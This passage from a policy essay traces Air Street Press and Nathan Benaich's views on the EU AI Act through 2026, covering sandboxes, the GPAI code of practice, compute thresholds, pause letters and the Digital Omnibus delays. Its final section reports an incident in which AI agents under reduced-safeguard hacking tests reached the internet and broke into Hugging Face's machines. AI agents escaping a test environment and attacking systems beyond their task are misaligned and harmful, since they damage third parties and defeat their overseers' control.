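The Act has some incentives of its own. A company that joins a sandbox and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what it does there. In 2025, the Commission planned for national sandboxes to open by August 2026. The amendment also allows the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies. The Commission had proposed starting it in 2028. Cutler doubts sandboxes, mentioning them only as places where innovation "supposedly thrives".

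The last proposal is to move projects such as EuroHPC to private companies or cloud partnerships, so that the market allots computing time by price instead of peer review. That would be faster, but small AI companies now get this time free, and Cutler does not say whether they would have to pay. If the EU gave them vouchers to spend with a cloud company of their choice, the scheme would resemble the Chinese city programmes that Air Street praised in 2024 and would fit Benaich's 2023 request for cloud capacity for startups better than anything else in the essay. It would also suit Air Street as an investor in computing suppliers.

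The EU was already moving partly in this direction. The *AI Continent Action Plan* proposed up to five AI gigafactories, computing sites with more than 100,000 advanced processors each, as public-private partnerships, with private investors covering whatever public grants did not. EuroHPC JU puts the cost of each at €4 to €5 billion. In April 2025 the Commission promised the official call for bids by the end of that year, but by March 2026 EuroHPC was planning it for the spring. This delay is a better example of European slowness than the review times in Cutler's case study.

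### The RAAIS panel and "sovereign AI"

In June 2025 Benaich's annual conference, the Research and Applied AI Summit (RAAIS), held a panel on AI and the state. The speakers were Chris Yiu, who leads Meta's policy work in Europe, Benedict Macon-Cooney of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, and Lionel Laurent of Bloomberg. Macon-Cooney called Brussels "the regulator of first resort and the innovator of last". Yiu said the Act had begun as a law on high-risk applications but was now about "regulating the base technology itself". He overstated the change, since the Act still contains all its rules for high-risk applications. His objection repeats the earlier argument about whether to regulate uses or models, and Meta trains large models and would have duties under the new rules.

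The comments between the quotations are by Air Street Press, and presumably by Benaich, since one mentions "my recent essay for Fortune". They mostly support the panel's view. Air Street writes that European companies now fear the Act will make them slower and less competitive, adds "What a surprise!", and describes Europe as "still debating the instruction manual". The write-up contains no new evidence about the Act and no defence of it from any speaker. Macon-Cooney also said that few countries can own every layer of AI, just as most countries have a national airline but buy their aircraft from Boeing or Airbus. Air Street was more sceptical of this comparison, and remarked that Europe and America might like it less if each did not have its own aircraft maker.

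The Fortune essay is a better guide to Benaich's own thinking at the time because he signed it. In *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding*, Benaich (2025) argued that governments were wasting money on national AI models. A French lab can keep its model in a French data centre, but the chips, the software and many of the tools for preparing data are American. Models quickly become outdated. Mistral had been Europe's great hope until more efficient Chinese models such as DeepSeek's overtook it. He wanted countries to invest instead in expert data, security, open-source engineering tools and chips that are "good enough", though not as good as Nvidia's.

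Benaich never mentions the AI Act. He says that America and China have ecosystems and Europe does not yet, and he attributes this to missing infrastructure and skills, not regulation. His essay continues his 2023 programme much more directly than Cutler's does. It also raises a difficulty for Cutler's cloud partnerships, because the largest cloud companies are American and partnering with them would deepen the dependence Benaich warned about.

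In 2025 Benaich had thought national models largely symbolic, but a year later Air Street's position had shifted. *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, a first-person Air Street Press essay evidently by Benaich, followed a US government order that made Anthropic switch off its most capable model for all foreign nationals. The essay says a country needs a credible model of its own, on its own soil, to survive being cut off. He also told European companies to "build and hold" their own models and computing power where it matters. That advice is hard to reconcile with handing Europe's public supercomputers to a cloud provider, unless the provider is European.

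## July 2025 to December 2026: the code of practice, the burden on startups and the delayed rules

Many companies were putting off work on the AI Act in spring 2025 because "no one has told them what to do and how to comply", according to Neo Christopher Chung, an AI researcher and startup founder in Warsaw. Cutler quoted him in the essay that Benaich edited. Chung also complained that the EU writes a high-level framework for its laws and then "outsources its implementation" to advisory organisations. He gave the code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models as an example. The final code came out on 10 July 2025.

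### Who wrote the code and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, smaller companies, academics and rights holders, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. The code only explains how to meet duties that Articles 53 and 55 already impose and creates no new ones, as the law firm note Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) points out. The Commission and the member states' AI Board also had to accept the result. The EU can revise a code without passing a new law, which Air Street should appreciate, since it complained in 2023 that broad legislation adapts slowly.

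Chung's remark about waiting was fair when he made it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) lists three earlier drafts of the code, from November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version was due in May, but developers who waited for it had 23 days to prepare before the GPAI duties began on 2 August, although the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. The code did not help the German manufacturers in Cutler's essay, who needed guidance on high-risk systems.

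The code has three chapters, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The transparency chapter gives developers a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter gives practical steps for meeting the duty to have a copyright policy, such as obeying the files that websites use to keep crawlers out. Both chapters are for every GPAI provider.

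The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. They commit to assessing four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. They also send the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release. These commitments fill in much of what Article 55 leaves open. Developers still set their own limit for acceptable risk and have to justify it, so a cautious company has a procedure to follow but no fixed standard for when it has done enough.

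By April 2026 the Commission listed 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs, an Air Street portfolio company. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta was not on the list, and neither was Poolside, another Air Street company.

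Small developers such as the French company Pleias also signed, which is some evidence that they find the first two chapters tolerable. It is weak evidence about cost, because a company that expects to have duties anyway may sign just to avoid the extra work of the alternative.

Air Street said little about the finished code. The policy section of the July 2025 newsletter from Air Street Press, dated three days after the code was published, covers American copyright rulings and congressional hearings at length. Its only comment on Europe is a phrase about "the EU's hardening enforcement mandates", written when the Commission had no power to enforce the model rules. A web summary of that October's annual report, *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025), mentions the Act in one clause, about the practical demands of implementing it.

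### Two startups under the guidelines

The Commission also published guidelines in July 2025 on who counts as a GPAI provider. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Suppose a startup takes a model that needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and fine-tunes it on its own data with 10^21 FLOP. The threshold is

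(3 × 10^24) ÷ 3 = 10^24 FLOP,

a thousand times what the startup used. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, as in the EuroHPC example, this fine-tuning takes about 700 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is about $2,000. Reaching the threshold would cost about $2 million, so ordinary fine-tuning does not come close.

A second startup trains its own language model from scratch with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is twice the guideline figure for a GPAI model, so the startup has the four basic duties, or two of them if it releases the model as open source. It does not need the safety chapter, because its training compute is a fiftieth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the law presumes systemic risk. At the same price, the training run costs about $420,000, not counting staff and failed attempts.

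Many young companies can raise that much, so the lower tier does reach ordinary startups, as Air Street's argument about entrenchment requires, but only those that train their own models. The upper tier is also easier to reach than it was in 2024, when only the largest companies had crossed its threshold. On these assumptions, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million, which a well-funded startup can pay. More startups will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises it.

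### The letters of summer 2025

Shortly before the code came out, two groups of business leaders asked the EU to pause the Act. Johannes Schildt, who founded the Swedish health company Kry, wrote the first letter after Sweden's prime minister called for a freeze. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) counted close to 30 supporters, including Anton Osika of the software company Lovable, the investor Harry Stebbings and Steffen Tjerrild of Synthesia, which is in Air Street's portfolio. Neither Sifted's article nor FinTech Weekly's *EU AI Act Faces Backlash from Startup Leaders Demanding Implementation Pause* names Benaich as a signatory.

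The second letter came from more than 45 members of the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition brought together by the venture firm General Catalyst. They asked for a two-year pause on both the GPAI and the high-risk duties. The founders of Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed the letter, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). Both companies later signed the code. They may have found the final text better than they feared, or decided that refusing to sign would look worse.

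The letters offer little evidence of harm. Julia Elf, who runs a new company with Schildt, told Sifted that startups "may move elsewhere" and that investors might avoid Europe, while larger companies could afford to comply. This is Benaich's entrenchment argument again. But nobody in either Sifted article names a startup that had left, a product dropped or a sum spent on compliance. Most of the duties had not started, so these were predictions, made by people who would gain from a delay.

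Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company, said Mirakl was comfortable with 90% of the Act and had two main problems with the rest. One was that a deployer can become a provider by making a "substantial modification" to a system, a term he said nobody could define. The Act does define it, based on whether the change affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose, but gives no numerical threshold. Two weeks later, the Commission set a threshold for models, the one-third rule, but companies still had to judge changes to systems for themselves.

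Weber's other problem was diverging national interpretations of the Act, which Alexandru Voica of Synthesia likewise warned would fragment the single market. This is a good argument for common guidance and standards, which Brussels would have to work to produce, but a poor one against having an EU law, because without one each member state could write its own.

Delays by national governments have since given the critics more support. Of the 21 member states surveyed in Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026), only Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia had a national AI law in force by June 2026. Ten others, including France and Germany, had only proposed laws to name authorities, define their powers and set penalties.

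Opponents of a pause responded on 9 July with Open Future's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), supported by more than 50 civil society organisations, experts and academics. They feared that simplification would weaken accountability and the protection of fundamental rights. They pointed to a drawback of delay that the founders' letters leave out. If the high-risk rules start later, a job applicant rejected by a faulty system will go without the Act's safeguards for longer.

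Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness shaped the EU's agenda, took a middle position later in 2025. In remarks quoted in Sifted's *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*, he said the code and the Commission's guidelines had "clarified responsibilities" for model developers. He wanted a pause only for the high-risk stage, until the drawbacks were better understood. Because Draghi is no defender of heavy regulation, it matters that he was satisfied, or nearly so, with the part of the Act that Air Street had criticised most.

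### Money as the larger obstacle

Benaich's writing from this period gives more weight to capital than to regulation. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025) noted that the 2025 report showed the United States far ahead in private investment and AI supercomputing. In an interview that October, Benaich criticised the EU's $1.1 billion AI initiative as far too small next to American and Chinese spending, according to TBPN Digest's written summary, *Nathan Benaich on the State of AI* (2025).

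The sum probably comes from the AI adoption strategy that the Commission had launched that month. If so, comparing it with the cost of American data centres is unfair, because the money was meant to help companies use AI and was not the EU's whole budget for computing.

A year later, Benaich made the comparison more carefully in *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). He put the planned capital spending of four American cloud companies at about $733 billion for 2026. The EU's first contribution to its gigafactories was €1 billion, part of a plan to raise up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money. He warned that these are different measures and that the EU programme is only part of European investment. Even the full €30 billion, which will take years to spend, is about a twentieth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

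A gap of that size is hard to blame on the AI Act. Regulation may discourage some investors, as Elf feared, but American cloud companies pay for data centres out of profits that no European company has. Air Street raised its own third fund in March 2026, seven months after the GPAI duties began to apply, which is weak evidence against the idea that investors were fleeing. Benaich has an interest in this argument too. In September 2025 he announced in *Guide to AI* that Air Street was partnering with Nvidia on a £2 billion investment in British AI.

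His most direct recent statement about the Act is in his June 2026 essay on sovereignty for Air Street Press. He described Europe's answer to the American companies as the AI Act plus capital that was "a rounding error by comparison". But he wrote that "the instinct to govern this technology is right" and that Europe's failure was a lack of ambition. He acknowledged the objection that regulation is a form of power, and replied that a rule book cannot replace the industry it governs.

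This is a milder position than his 2023 warning that large-scale legislation would slow progress. He now treats the Act as more insufficient than harmful. He still thinks a government should be a demanding early customer for AI "rather than writing rules for systems it has only ever imported". His model for good regulation was the sandbox that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016, where startups could test products on real customers under supervision. The AI Act also requires sandboxes, which Benaich does not mention. Finland, one of the four countries with an AI law in force, was still waiting for its sandbox bill that month.

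### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The EU refused to stop the Act in 2025 but promised to simplify it, and the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus that November. VinciWorks' *Brussels blinks on AI* attributes the delays it introduced to intense industry lobbying and worries about competitiveness. Legislators said the delays were needed because standards and national authorities were late. The two explanations are compatible, because the lobbyists had been complaining about the same problems. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

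| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of GPAI providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers and fines over GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The business leaders who wanted a two-year pause on everything got a 16-month delay for hiring tools and similar systems, a 12-month delay for AI in regulated products, and no delay for models. This is close to what Draghi had asked for. The delays help startups that sell high-risk software much more than those that train models.

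The delay gives the Commission and the standards bodies time to produce the guidance that companies were missing, but it also makes the Act slower, and slowness was Cutler's main complaint. The rules for AI in regulated products will now start more than seven years after the Commission first proposed them. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), which criticizes the high-risk rules as too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly gave Brussels more time. That judgment is too harsh on some of the relief for smaller companies, but right about the central duties, which startups will still face in December 2027.

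### A forecast of softer rules

Air Street's 2024 State of AI Report had predicted that early implementation of the Act would be softer than anticipated, "after lawmakers worry they've overreached". The 2025 edition graded the prediction "Partial" because the Commission was phasing in the obligations and relying first on a voluntary code, according to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

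Neither fact supports the grade. The staged timetable and the code were both in the law that took effect in August 2024, two months before Air Street made the prediction, so they cannot show that lawmakers had second thoughts. By the time of the grading, the Commission had promised to simplify the Act, which was better evidence. The report grades its own predictions, and State of AI Report (2026) advises readers to treat partial grades "with appropriate suspicion".

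The Omnibus later proved the forecast right about the direction, at least for high-risk systems, though it came after the one-year deadline. The forecast was wrong about models, because the duties and the Commission's powers started on time. Air Street does not revise its grades, so the prediction is still graded a partial success. None of the 19 forecasts in the two later editions is about the EU's law.

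### Enforcement begins

The Commission's powers over GPAI providers began on 2 August 2026. Benaich barely mentions this or the Omnibus in his main texts of the year. The news sections of Air Street Press's April newsletter cover a New York bill on chatbots that give professional advice, but not the amendment then being negotiated in Brussels. The June essay criticises the Act without mentioning that the EU was changing it. Benaich does not mention the Act in the October essay that launched the 2026 report.

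That essay does describe an incident that bears on the old dispute over whether to regulate models or their uses. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when AI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private repositories. About 700 agents joined the attack after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible.

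The harm came from a developer's own test, not a customer's misuse of a product, so a law limited to applications such as hiring or medical devices would not have covered it. The Act's systemic-risk duties include risks from a model's development, but they may not apply here because the Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. Still, the incident is better evidence for duties on developers than anything available in 2023, when Mensch argued against them.

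Benaich concluded from it that a poorly specified objective can cause harm far beyond the original task. He then asked about proposals from AI companies and their staff to slow development: who can require a pause, what permits a restart and how anyone verifies compliance. The Act partly answers the first and last questions. The AI Office can inspect a model and have it withdrawn from the European market, but it has no general power to halt training in another country.
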